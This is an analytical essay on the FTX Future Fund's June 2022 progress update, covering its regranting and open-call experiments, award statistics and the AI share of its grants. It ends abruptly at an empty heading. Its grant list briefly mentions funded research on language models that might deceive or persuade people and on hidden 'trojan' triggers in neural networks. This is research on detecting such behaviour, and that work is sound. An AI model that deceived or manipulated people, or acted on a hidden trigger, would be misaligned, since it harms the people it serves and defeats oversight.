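# The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 Progress Update

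## What the Future Fund set out to test, February to May 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund, active from February to November 2022, that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its only general progress report, the *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), the staff counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million and judged the methods of giving they had tried by then.

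The Future Fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded in 2019. Bankman-Fried was the main donor to the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund. His colleagues Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also gave large sums. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and 25-year prison sentence (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026).

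Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. At 20, he had set out to "earn to give", or make as much money as he could in order to give it away. Most of the fund's staff and many of its grantees also came from EA. The fund focused on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

By early 2022 effective altruism's richest donors had more money than they knew how to spend well. That May, William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement who had joined the fund's team, put Bankman-Fried's wealth at an estimated $24 billion in *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022). This was on top of the roughly $14 billion behind Open Philanthropy, until then the movement's dominant funder. Even if the Future Fund gave away $300 million in its first year, it would fall $1.2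 billion short of spending one year's return on Bankman-Fried's and Wang's assets. MacAskill warned that crypto fortunes are volatile and that FTX could crash, but he thought the movement should prepare for more money. He also thought that trying things out had become more worthwhile relative to long desk research on small and medium-sized grants.

### The launch

The fund opened on 28 February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) introduced a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner (the "leopold" of the byline), Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. They planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle manage $1 billion. Their areas of interest included the safe development of artificial intelligence, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between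 great powers, and effective altruism itself. Beckstead told a reader that the areas were in no particular order, and the team disagreed internally about how to rank them. Charities and companies could both apply. The team most wanted "massively scalable" projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively.

The Future Fund's main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A funding model is a procedure for finding and approving grants, and a scalable one can give away much more money without a matching rise in staff hours. The team started two tests at once, an open call for applications and a scheme called regranting, and hoped to offer large prizes later in the year. They also had early ideas about recruiting founders for projects they wanted to see, and thought this might become their main focus.

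The Future Fund began with the decentralized methods because they seemed quick to try without much staff time, and because outsiders might see things the team would miss. It had no specialist program officers, partly because it wanted to find out how many good ideas each field had before specializing.

They also said in advance how they would respond to the results. They would continue or expand methods that worked. If a bold experiment failed, that should convince them to try "something entirely different". If decentralized approaches failed, they would probably lean towards funder-led ones, in which the funder takes the initiative in launching the projects it wants. The announcement set no numerical threshold for success or failure, such as a number of new founders or staff hours per good grant, so the people who designed the tests would also judge whether they had been decisive.

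### Regranting

Under regranting, outside individuals, whom the fund called regrantors, get budgets from which they recommend grants. The fund normally approves these after screening. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the launch post, started from the observation that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, but someone who works in the right field or knows the right people may.

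The team designed the core of the regranting scheme in early January, started a pilot with about 20 people in late February, and expanded it in early April to more than 100 regrantors. They set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. Some regrantors came from the team's networks, and others could apply by recommending at least one grant and filling in a short form. The team leaned towards people without easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget.

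A regrant then went through these steps:

1. The regrantor received a budget. The launch post gave a typical range of $250,000 to a few million dollars; by June the range started at $100,000, with more budgets near the bottom than the top.
2. The regrantor found a person or project, dealt with them directly and sent the fund a recommendation.
3. Staff screened the recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest, effects on the effective altruism community and fit with the foundation's charitable status. They could suggest improvements, but their presumption was to approve.
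4. The fund usually decided within 72 hours, and then arranged the payment.

Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, but the fund could refuse a grant if it was uncomfortable with the connection. The fund was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported, because the aim was to find new things to fund.

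The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed projects they had seeded, and the fund could top up the budgets of active regrantors. Paying by volume gave regrantors a reason to spend. The counterweight was the quality component, which the fund itself judged.

Alongside the regrantors, the fund signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could use a streamlined form and received some deference from staff. The fund chose partly at random who took part in which version of the program. Beckstead and colleagues explained in June that they wanted to try several versions. Beckstead had earlier given two other reasons for randomizing, fairness and lower "expressive stakes". By the second, he presumably meant that being passed over would say less about a person's standing.

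The regrantors' names stayed private. When asked at the launch whether it would announce them, the fund replied that it had no plans to, without giving a reason. When the question came up again in July, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, suggested several reasons. Jeff Kaufman expected that people seeking grants would overwhelm anyone on a public list. Ryan Carey thought a list would make the system easy to game. Another user, Gavin, said a known regrantor would have to wonder about the motives of every new acquaintance, but also listed nepotism and weak accountability among the risks of privacy.

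Keeping regrantors' names private also limited how much the scheme could help people with unorthodox ideas. MacAskill had argued that regranting would help them because they could now get money from many sources with different views, but applicants could not approach a regrantor whose name was secret. Those outside the regrantors' circles had to use the open call or hope that a regrantor would seek them out.

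### The open call

The open call ran for three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March. The fund aimed to describe what it wanted, make applying easy and spread the word on Twitter. The call centred on a published list of projects that the team wanted somebody to start. *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) offered $5,000 for each new idea good enough to add to the list. Applicants could propose a project from the list or one of their own, and could ask for any amount. Founders of new organisations also had to send a one-minute video.

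The fund received more than 1,700 applications. Two people reviewed each one, and two or more experts in the field also read most of those that the fund went on to support. On its website, the fund said it expected to decide on most proposals within 14 days. It would probably approve a request for under $1 million within a week if the staff understood it, liked it and saw no major danger in it. It would quickly reject poor fits, and take longer to decide on large grants or grants that affected whole communities.

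This was difficult for a team of four with outside help, and in early April applicants were asking on the forum where their answers were. About 30 of the more complicated applications were still open by 21 April, and about 99% of applicants had a decision by 10 May. One applicant, who had been told to expect news by 20 April, wrote to the fund in early May but got an answer only after complaining in a public comment. Beckstead conceded that the team should perhaps have communicated more carefully, but said the website's wording, which allowed exceptions for complex cases, matched what had happened pretty closely.

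### Staff-led grants

The staff also used grants and investments to fund projects they had found themselves, outside both programs. Beckstead and colleagues said they were not testing a scalable model this way, just funding some projects they came across and thought were good ideas. Beckstead had done much the same at Open Philanthropy, so nobody expected to learn much about method. Yet by the end of June, more than half of the fund's money had gone out this way.

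### The worries of spring 2022

The fund began spending while effective altruists were arguing about money. On 12 April, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) described how a movement once uneasy about restaurant meals now paid for students' dinners, retreats and transatlantic flights. Rosenfeld thought that most of this spending was probably justified, but saw two dangers in it. It looked wasteful and self-serving to outsiders, and even to some committed members. It also gave people a reason to profess longtermism without examining it. Some organisers of student groups had admitted to doubts but went where the funding was anyway. To the extent that money shaped belief, the movement depended on the judgment of a few grantmakers.

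In the most upvoted reply, the user evhub took the opposite view. The movement had previously been reluctant to spend money even when the benefits clearly outweighed the costs, and evhub had seen this as a sign that people did not take their ideals seriously.

Beckstead responded for the fund on 10 May. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), Beckstead rejected the impression that the fund approved grants on a whim, and listed what happened before a typical one went out:

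1. A staff member or a regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member screened it for red flags. Where necessary, others then looked at legal and publicity risks, interference with other funders' work, harm to the community and other dangers.
3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. A second staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone independent gave the final sign-off.

He explained that such a small team could handle so much money because it relied on the regrantors and on more than a dozen outside advisers, many of them at Open Philanthropy. He added that the fund had done little community-building so far and was not the main funder of the spending people were complaining about.

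The list is a fair answer to the charge that the fund had no process, but it is weaker evidence that the grants were good. Four of the five steps could apply to any funder, and the second, the only detailed one, is about avoiding harm. When a reader asked about cost-effectiveness estimates, Beckstead said that staff made rough calculations mainly when they disagreed about a large grant or a whole area, which was a minority of decisions. Peter Wildeford pointed out that it was hard for outsiders to criticise grants that the fund had not disclosed. Another forum user, in *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, had asked which projects the fund had chosen, as most foundations release some such information.

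Wildeford also asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could then damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund replied. The safeguards in Beckstead's post covered only where the money was going, not where it came from.

### The dispute over feedback

The longest exchange under the post was about the roughly 1,600 applicants the fund had rejected without giving reasons. A user called Tee said project leaders were struggling to understand the decisions. An established organisation that got nothing, or less than it had asked for, might have to explain this to its supporters without knowing the reason.

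Beckstead's main defence of the policy was that giving everyone detailed feedback would significantly reduce what the team could achieve that year. He did not want to rush to hire someone to do it, because early hires shape an organisation. He also feared that badly worded replies would anger applicants. He thought any one such reply was unlikely to lead to a Twitter row or a legal threat, but across thousands of replies, one probably would. Bankman-Fried, who joined the discussion, said that constructive feedback on thousands of applications was impossible.

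Ferenc Huszár doubted that both of the fund's claims could hold for long. He reasoned that if a team could read thousands of proposals within two weeks and allocate money well as a result, it must have formed opinions it could share. Robert Wiblin defended the fund, saying he would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it. Two weeks later, Linch (2022) argued similarly in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time.

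The critics' best reply was that hardly anyone was asking for detail. The user Khorton suggested a few standard answers, such as that a project was out of scope, or that it was in scope but the reviewers lacked confidence in its team or plan. John Maxwell had seen a similar system succeed at TripleByte, a company that interviewed software engineers. Interviewers there ticked boxes, each of which added prewritten advice to the candidate's email. Maxwell estimated that this took about 30 extra seconds per candidate, which for 1,600 applicants comes to some 13 hours, plus the time to write the advice. Standard wording also addressed much of the legal concern, since a lawyer could vet it once, and in Maxwell's experience companies greatly overestimate that risk. The feedback only had to be better than the explanation a rejected applicant would otherwise invent, and the ones Maxwell had heard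 were mostly very cynical.

Some objections still apply to a tick-box form. Charles He thought that applicants would read too much into which standard answer they received. But Beckstead's argument was based on the effort that detailed replies take, and such a form avoids most of it. Wiblin granted that choosing the main reason from a list was "probably fine/good". Beckstead had called the TripleByte model interesting and said that the team would return to the question at its next open call, which never took place.

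He did accept one general criticism, that the fund had been "under-communicating", and promised a review of its work within the next month or so. The review appeared on 30 June.

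## What the update counted, and how much went to AI

In its June update, the Future Fund (2022) sorted its 262 grants and investments by route, size and area of interest. The table gives the fund's figures for each route, along with averages and shares calculated from them.

| Route | Awards | Money | Average award | Share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | about $185,000 | 23% |
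| Open call | 69 | $26M to $27M | about $385,000 | 20% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | about $2.9M | 55% |
| All routes | 262 | $132M | about $500,000 | |

About 55% of the money went out through the one route that was not a test of a funding model, though the two tests produced 237 of the 262 awards, or 90%. A funder doesn't need to put most of its money into such tests, because many modest grants can show whether outsiders find good projects. But the fund was looking for methods that could handle very large sums, and by mid-June regrantors had used less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for their trial.

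The 55% staff-led share also depends on how one grant is classified. The largest staff-led award was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that makes its own grants on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. The Future Fund described this as another experiment with regranting, through an organisation instead of individuals. If the $15 million counts as a test, the staff-led share falls to 44% and the tests account for most of the money.

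The $132 million includes both grants and investments, which might have returned money to the fund. The investments included $10 million for the vaccine company HelixNano and $1 million for Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market platform. Beckstead and colleagues gave no separate total for investments. The $132 million excludes about $25 million in grants that they expected to make soon but had not fully settled.

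The update has some small inconsistencies. Its summary gives $26 million for the open call, while the detailed section gives $27 million. The higher figure fits better, because the open call's awards of $50,000 or more already come to about $27 million. Even with that figure, the three routes add up to $131 million, not $132 million, presumably because the staff rounded each amount to the nearest million. The update also gives the number of grant recommenders as "more than 50" in one place and "more than 60" in another.

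### Large and small awards

Most of the money was in a few large awards. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more made up 16% of the number and $109 million, or 83%, of the value. Another 102 awards of between $50,000 and $500,000 totaled $20 million. The remaining 119 awards, each less than $50,000, totaled about $2 million, an average of roughly $17,000. The median of all 262 awards was among the smallest in the $50,000 to $500,000 group, so the overall average of $500,000 is a poor guide to the size of a typical award.

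Four staff-led awards made up a third of the total:

- $15 million for Longview Philanthropy.
- About $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, supports student groups and maintains online resources.
- $10 million for HelixNano, to put a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants through preclinical and first-phase trials.
- $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which offers scholarships and a summer program to promising high school students.

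Staff-led awards dominate the totals because of four decisions. Without them, the three routes would have been nearly equal, with $31 million from regranting, $29 million from staff-led awards and about $27 million from the open call.

Regranting was just as lopsided on a smaller scale. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for about $23 million, roughly three quarters of the regranted money, while 110 regrants of under $50,000 totaled $2 million. The average of $185,000 is therefore far more than most recipients got. Many of the small regrants went to students or people changing careers. Open call awards were more even in size. Of the 69 awards, 49 were between $50,000 and $500,000, and only six were smaller.

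### The AI share

The fund sorted its awards into ten named areas and "Other". The next table ranks them by money and splits each total by route.

| Area | Awards | Total | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 61 | $34M | $7M | $3M | $24M |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | $30M | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| Artificial Intelligence | 76 | $20M | $11M | $5M | $5M |
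| Other | 17 | $16M | under $1M | $1M | $15M |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 18 | $10M | $3M | $2M | $5M |
| Epistemic Institutions | 21 | $8M | $4M | $3M | $0 |
| Economic Growth | 9 | $7M | $5M | under $1M | $2M |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | $3M | $1M | under $1M | $2M |
| Great Power Relations | 6 | $2M | under $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 4 | $1M | under $1M | under $1M | $1M |
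| Space Governance | 7 | under $1M | under $1M | under $1M | $0 |

Artificial intelligence received 76 of the 262 awards (29%), more than any other area. It ranked third by value, with $20 million (15%), behind effective altruism (26%) and biorisk (23%). Because the original figures were rounded, AI's exact share of the money could be anywhere from 14.7% to 15.6%.

The gap between 29% and 15% comes from the size of the awards. The average AI award was about $260,000, against $1 million in biorisk and $560,000 in effective altruism. Much of the biorisk money went to companies and laboratories developing vaccines, diagnostics and protective equipment, while AI grants more often paid for one person's time. A single large award also raised the total in each of the two leading areas. Without the awards to the Centre for Effective Altruism and HelixNano, each area would have had about $20 million,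 the same as AI. This comparison slightly favors AI, because it still includes AI's own large awards.

AI received about 35% of the money given out by regrantors, 19% of the money from the open call and 7% of the money from staff-led grantmaking. Regrantors handled less than a quarter of the fund's spending but more than half of its AI spending.

Two awards of about $5 million each make up roughly half of the AI total. One was a regrant to Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Without it, AI's share of the regranted money would drop from 35% to about 23%. The other was the only staff-led AI award. The remaining 74 AI awards total about $10 million, or 8% of what the fund gave excluding the two large awards.

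Beckstead and colleagues did not name the recipient of the staff-led AI award. They listed five of their largest staff-led awards, but not necessarily the five largest. The Atlas Fellowship's $5 million grant matched the AI award in size, but its scholarships fit better under "Empowering Exceptional People", where staff-led awards also totaled $5 million.

Two awards affect the shares by value so heavily that those shares are poor evidence of how much each group cared about AI. Counting awards gives a steadier comparison, because one big grant cannot distort it. AI accounted for 60 of the 168 regrants (36%), 15 of the 69 open-call awards (22%) and one of the 25 staff-led awards (4%). The groups rank in the same order as they do by value, so regrantors do seem to have favoured AI more than the staff did when the staff found projects themselves. The open call is harder to interpret, because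 the fund did not publish how many of the 1,700 applications were about AI. The 15 awards could mean that few people applied with AI projects or that reviewers turned many down.

### What the AI label covers

The $20 million overlaps a good deal with the fund's spending on AI safety, meaning work to prevent harm from AI systems, but the two figures are not the same. Readers could easily confuse them because the Future Fund (2022) had called this area "the safe development of artificial intelligence" at its launch.

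Some awards combined AI safety with other aims. A $1 million regrant to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, paid for two people to work for three years on AI policy and the immigration of highly skilled workers. The Public Editor Project, whose subject was journalism, received $500,000 to label misinformation and faulty reasoning in news articles with the help of machine learning. The update gives only a total for each area and doesn't show which area each of these awards was counted under, so readers can't use it to re-sort the $20 million.

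AI safety work could also be counted in other categories. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million to run LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, and to maintain offices for effective altruist organisations. EffiSciences received $135,000 to promote research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change among French students and academics. Longview could spend part of its $15 million on AI, because its remit included "other longtermist issues". Even a small part of that sum would be large compared with most of the fund's AI grants. The Longview grant was probably the single staff-led award under "Other", since the amounts match.

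The total also depends on how individual projects are counted. Anyone who doubts that Ought's research assistant made AI safer would subtract $5 million, a quarter of the AI money. Someone who considers LessWrong and its offices part of the field would add $2 million. The $20 million is a reasonable rough figure for the fund's direct support of AI work up to June, most of it about safety, but it isn't precise enough to show the fund's spending on AI safety to within a few million dollars.

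### What the AI money paid for

Many of the AI awards were small sums for individuals. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing power for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. More than 20 promising university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study or research, mostly in AI safety.

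Other regrants paid for training and a new organisation. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning, deep learning and technical safety topics to as many as 100 students over nine weeks, or about $4,900 a student if every place was filled. Apart Research received $95,000 to start up as an AI safety organisation. It planned a platform for sharing research ideas and teaching materials, and wanted to bring new people into the field.

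Regrantors also backed prizes, which let a funder pay for a result without first choosing who should produce it. Their largest AI prize was $250,000 for a contest on "inverse scaling". Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and contestants had to find tasks on which the larger models do worse. Such tasks matter for safety because they may reveal faults that grow as developers build bigger models. Another $50,000 went to a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, on detecting "trojans", hidden conditions under which a neural network suddenly changes its behaviour. A further $30,000 funded three prizes at a computer vision conference for papers on adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it.

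AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a widely cited 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people, and to analyze and publish the results. Comparing the two surveys, six years apart, could show whether researchers had come to expect this sooner.

The open call put more of its AI money into universities. Its largest named AI award, nearly a third of its AI money, was $1.5 million to Cornell University for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. Beckstead and colleagues singled it out as an AI project they might not otherwise have considered. Three other university grants probably came from the open call too, because they were not regrants and the only staff-led AI award was much larger. The fund gave $800,000 for Anca Dragan's work at the University of California, Berkeley, on algorithms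 that learn what people value, and $600,000 for Sergey Levine's study there of how language models combined with reinforcement learning might deceive or persuade people. It also gave $380,000 to Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge to train language models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helps non-experts judge them.

Ought's $5 million, more than three times Levine's grant, was for Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find relevant papers, extract information from them and organise it by concept. Beckstead and colleagues thought the work would help AI safety indirectly, by contributing to research on "process-based systems", in which people supervise the steps an AI takes to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. If that worked, people might be able to oversee AI on questions where they could not easily check the answer.

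In September 2023 the charity Ought spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose (Ought 2023). Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, moved most of its staff there and kept an equity stake. Three directors with no conflicts of interest, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided on the sale with the help of lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought argued that Elicit could now raise money and grow, and that the stake made the deal financially prudent for Ought too.

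The new company raised $9 million in its first funding round, and Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. By 2026 it was also selling to drug companies and supporting systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. In May 2026 Elicit published results from 994 reviews by Cochrane, which is known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. The system found 95% of the relevant studies when searching, and scored 97% at screening abstracts, 99% at screening full texts and 96% at extracting data. Since July, customers have been able to connect their own AI agents to Elicit.

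Elicit has done well as a product. The safety case for the grant is harder to judge from these results, because a tool can be accurate and popular without helping people supervise a more capable AI. The Cochrane test comes closest to testing that case, since it breaks a long piece of research into stages and scores each one separately. But medical reviews have published answers to compare with, and the supervision problem Ought set out to solve is hardest where no such answers exist.

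## What the fund concluded about each way of giving

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund's staff favoured regranting, were less keen on the open call, and thought the staff-led grants had gone about as they had predicted. They had wanted to learn how cost-effective each method was, how much time it took from staff and others, how far it could grow, and whether it produced grants they would otherwise have missed.

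The staff reached these conclusions when the fund had been open for only four months and regranting had run at full size for less than three. They could say how their decisions looked to them, but few grantees had had time to produce anything. For the two methods they were testing, the staff listed the outcomes they cared about and compared each with what they had expected. They had not published those expectations in enough detail for outsiders to check the comparison.

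| Method | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Finding promising projects unknown to staff | Better than expected |
| Regranting | Launching new projects | Promising, too early to tell |
| Regranting | Bringing in new people | Promising, too early to tell |
| Regranting | Avoiding waste | Better than expected, but too early to tell |
| Regranting | Avoiding ill-advised or harmful grants | Better than expected |
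| Regranting | Avoiding quarrels over who got budgets | Better than expected |
| Regranting | Limiting staff time | About as expected |
| Open call | Attracting founders from outside the movement | Worse than expected |
| Open call | Getting ambitious proposals from effective altruists | Somewhat better than expected |
| Open call | Getting massively scalable projects | Worse than expected |
| Open call | Launching projects from the fund's list of ideas | About as expected |
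| Open call | Discovering other projects in the fund's areas | As expected in biosecurity, worse elsewhere |
| Open call | Limiting staff time | Worse than expected |

### Regranting

Regranting did best on things the staff could observe straight away. They thought few proposals looked wasteful or harmful, though they admitted that cautious screening might have made them miss some good grants. They withheld judgment on new projects and new people, the outcomes closest to the scheme's purpose. The founders' previous records looked impressive, but the staff had not yet seen enough of their new work. Much of the evidence about new people came from grants under $50,000 to people learning skills or changing careers, and those grants could take years to show results.

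The staff's best example of speed was a grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and offered to recommend funding for full-time work on biosecurity policy. Leach had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned the firm down. The $175,000 paid for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This is a good example because Leach would probably have joined the firm without a quick answer from the fund. But it is only one case, which the fund chose itself, and in June nobody could know what Leach's work would achieve.

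Some regrantors told the fund that having a budget had changed them. One said they had become "much less complacent" and now asked how to make good ideas happen. Beckstead and colleagues liked this because they wanted effective altruists to spend less time on abstract debate about the movement. But the fund chose which comments to publish, and it was paying the people who made them.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. Most had been in the program for only about ten weeks, so it was too early to count inactivity as failure. Still, the staff's good opinion of regranting was based on the minority who had started quickly, and was weak evidence of how well the others would spend the roughly $70 million that remained. When it launched the program, the Future Fund had also hoped to discover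 people who could become strong grantmakers, but the staff did not rate its success at this in June.

### What the regrantors' judgment added

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they would not have known about most of the regrants by default. But they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of all the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring much to the regrantor.

Both can be true, because someone who hasn't heard of a project can still see its merits once it is described. On this reading, regrantors mostly supplied information, and the staff could have reached the same decisions if they had met the same people. That fits the original case for the program. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a forum post that praised the program, also argued that each new kind of grantmaker spots talent that others overlook.

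The two claims use different units, though, and the first may be less impressive than it sounds. It counts grants, and about two thirds of the regrants were small and totaled only $2 million, or 6% of the regranted money. So most regrants could have been new to the staff even if they already knew about every large one. The fund did not publish the share of regranted money that went to unfamiliar projects. The staff would have found at least one large recipient anyway, because Manifold Markets, which got a $1 million regrant, also applied through the open call.

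The 80% figure leaves about 20%, or $6 million, that the staff might not have approved without deferring to a regrantor. Even if this included all the small regrants, about $4 million of it must have gone to larger ones. Those larger grants are the ones to examine to judge the value of deference, because they could include both excellent projects whose merits only a regrantor could see and mistakes that the staff would otherwise have stopped.

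Beckstead and colleagues offered the 80% as a sign that little money was being wasted. It shows only that the regrantors and the staff mostly agreed, which is reassuring to the extent that the staff's judgment was good. This agreement also weakens another of their arguments for regranting, that it covered the staff's blind spots and brought in a wider range of views, because a regrantor can correct a funder's judgment only by backing something the funder would have refused. Where the two agreed, deferring to the regrantor still spared the staff a full investigation.

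Some of the agreement may have come from regrantors guessing what the staff wanted. In November 2022, commenting on Deogin's *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), Charlie Guthmann described being approached by a regrantor who seemed stressed about proposing grants the fund would accept. Guthmann suspected that regranting was mainly a way to attract more applicants and filter out the worst.

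In the same discussion, Neel Nanda argued that regranting had given more than a handful of people control over the fund's money. Greg Colbourn replied that regrantors had influence but no control, since the fund could veto anything. Colbourn had been able to recommend grants but had no budget, and the fund had approved 11 of 21 recommendations, or 32% of the money requested, so the ten it refused were more than twice as large on average as the ones it accepted. Colbourn expected that people with budgets faced a lower bar, so this record can't be treated as typical of the main program. It does suggest that the fund deferred only to a limited extent to people without budgets, especially when they asked for a lot.

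### Whose time the fund counted

Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The two methods had distributed similar sums, but regranting had done so through far more awards, so the staff spent less than a quarter as long on the average regrant as on the average open-call grant, counting time spent on rejected applications. They expected the gap to widen, because much of the work on regranting had gone into setting it up.

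The staff also had a sense that their other activities generated more than twice as much value per unit of time as the open call. Dominik Peters asked whether this included the hours that regrantors put in, and nobody from the fund answered. Regrantors did the searching, conversations and write-ups that staff would otherwise have had to do, so leaving out their hours would overstate how much value regranting generated per unit of time.

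Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out, however, that the open call presumably took much more of applicants' time, though an hour of theirs should not count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's. If each of the 1,700 applicants spent five hours, the total was 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and 96% of them got nothing. A hundred regrantors would have had to spend 85 hours each to match that. A full count might therefore have favoured regranting too. The fund's narrower figure was still useful for deciding what a very small staff should do next.

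### The open call

Beckstead and colleagues concluded that the open call had gone "somewhat worse than expected", although they still considered the return on their time and money reasonable. They were most disappointed that hardly anyone from outside their circles founded projects in the fund's areas. They had hoped that a clear explanation, wide publicity and easy funding might prompt some people to do so, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas.

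In the most upvoted comment on the update, Locke_USA challenged this conclusion, doubting that three weeks was long enough for someone outside the movement, perhaps with a full-time job, to develop an idea worth funding. Locke_USA thought the result should hardly change anyone's mind. Minh Nguyen had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed, despite having connections to effective altruism and following Bankman-Fried on Twitter. Locke_USA's objection seems right, even though the call was well enough known to attract 1,700 applications, because founding an organisation is a bigger decision than filling in a form. The fund had learned that a short call promoted on Twitter does not produce many new founders, but not whether they would come forward with more time or a personal approach.

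The call for "massively scalable" projects also drew few that fit that description. The staff wanted projects that would start no larger than necessary and grow once they showed signs of working, without becoming much less cost-effective. Instead, they got "massive project applications", some asking for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once. The one clear success they named, the Atlas Fellowship, got its money through a staff-led grant.

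Applications from effective altruists were better than the staff expected. The staff had feared they would repeat proposals already sent to other funders, but some were new, interesting and large. One came from Ray Amjad, who received $300,000 to find talented young people around the world and connect them with support. The list of project ideas also had some effect, and played a major part in shaping Apollo Academic Surveys, which received $250,000 to collect the views of experts in many fields and publish them for free.

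In biosecurity, the call brought in projects on better protective equipment, killing pathogens and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. It yielded less in other areas. The staff had included exploratory subjects such as space governance to see what people would suggest, but got less than they had hoped. They often found applications vague or thought that applicants had forced an existing project into one of the fund's areas.

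The work took about twice as long as the staff had hoped. They decided most applications within roughly two weeks, but about 12% (some 200) took longer. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and their promise of quick decisions added to the strain. In July one applicant, kris.reiser, was still asking in the comments whether silence meant rejection, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of the fund's team followed up privately.

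### How 1,700 applications became 69 grants

The staff's acceptance figures may help explain where that time went. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About 43% of applications scored at least 4, and the fund supported 9% of those. About 20% scored at least 6, and the fund supported 18% of those. The table gives the numbers in each score band, calculated from these percentages and the total of 69 grants, assuming exactly 1,700 applications. The ranges allow for rounding.

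| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | 59 to 64 | about 18% |
| At least 4 but under 6 | about 390 | 0 to 10 | about 1% |
| Under 4 | about 970 | 0 to 7 | under 1% |

The best estimate is that about five of the 390 applications in the middle band led to grants. If the fund had rejected every application that scored under 6 after one reading, it would have missed between five and ten of its 69 grants, but avoided a second reading of about 1,360 applications.

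That looks like a good trade, but it depends on which grants the fund would have lost, since one outstanding project could be worth many ordinary ones. The trade might also have left the problem of borderline cases unsolved. The fund rejected around 280 applications that scored 6 or more, and some of the longest debates may have been about those, though the staff did not say. The figures also show only that the final decisions usually agreed with the first score. To find out whether the score picked out the best projects, the fund would have had to follow up some of the rejected ones.

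The call was less competitive than its overall acceptance rate of 4% suggests, because most applications had little to do with the fund's goals and the staff could reject them quickly. In a comment on Beckstead's May post, Linch had warned against reading much into such rates, since a funder can lower its rate by advertising to unsuitable people. Linch's example was Walmart, which had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in Washington, D.C., in 2014.

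Beckstead and colleagues had no plans for another open call in the next few months. If they ran one, they would consider four changes:

- Spending less time on borderline applications.
- Asking applicants to say more concretely what they would do and how it would help humanity survive or flourish over thousands of years.
- Asking about applicants' existing funding and their applications to other funders.
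- Leaving more of the reviewing to contractors or regrantors.

The pause made the secrecy of regrantors' names a bigger problem. The user quinn wanted a way to look up the email address of every regrantor interested in a given subject. Gavin, one of the users who opposed a public list, noted that the open call had previously balanced the private scheme, and wanted to know how the fund would now find new or peripheral applicants. One of Gavin's suggestions was to let regrantors describe anonymously what they wanted to fund and attach a form, which would have avoided most of the trouble. Linch advised people without contacts to try the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate funder that took applications from the public.

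### Staff-led grants and smaller experiments

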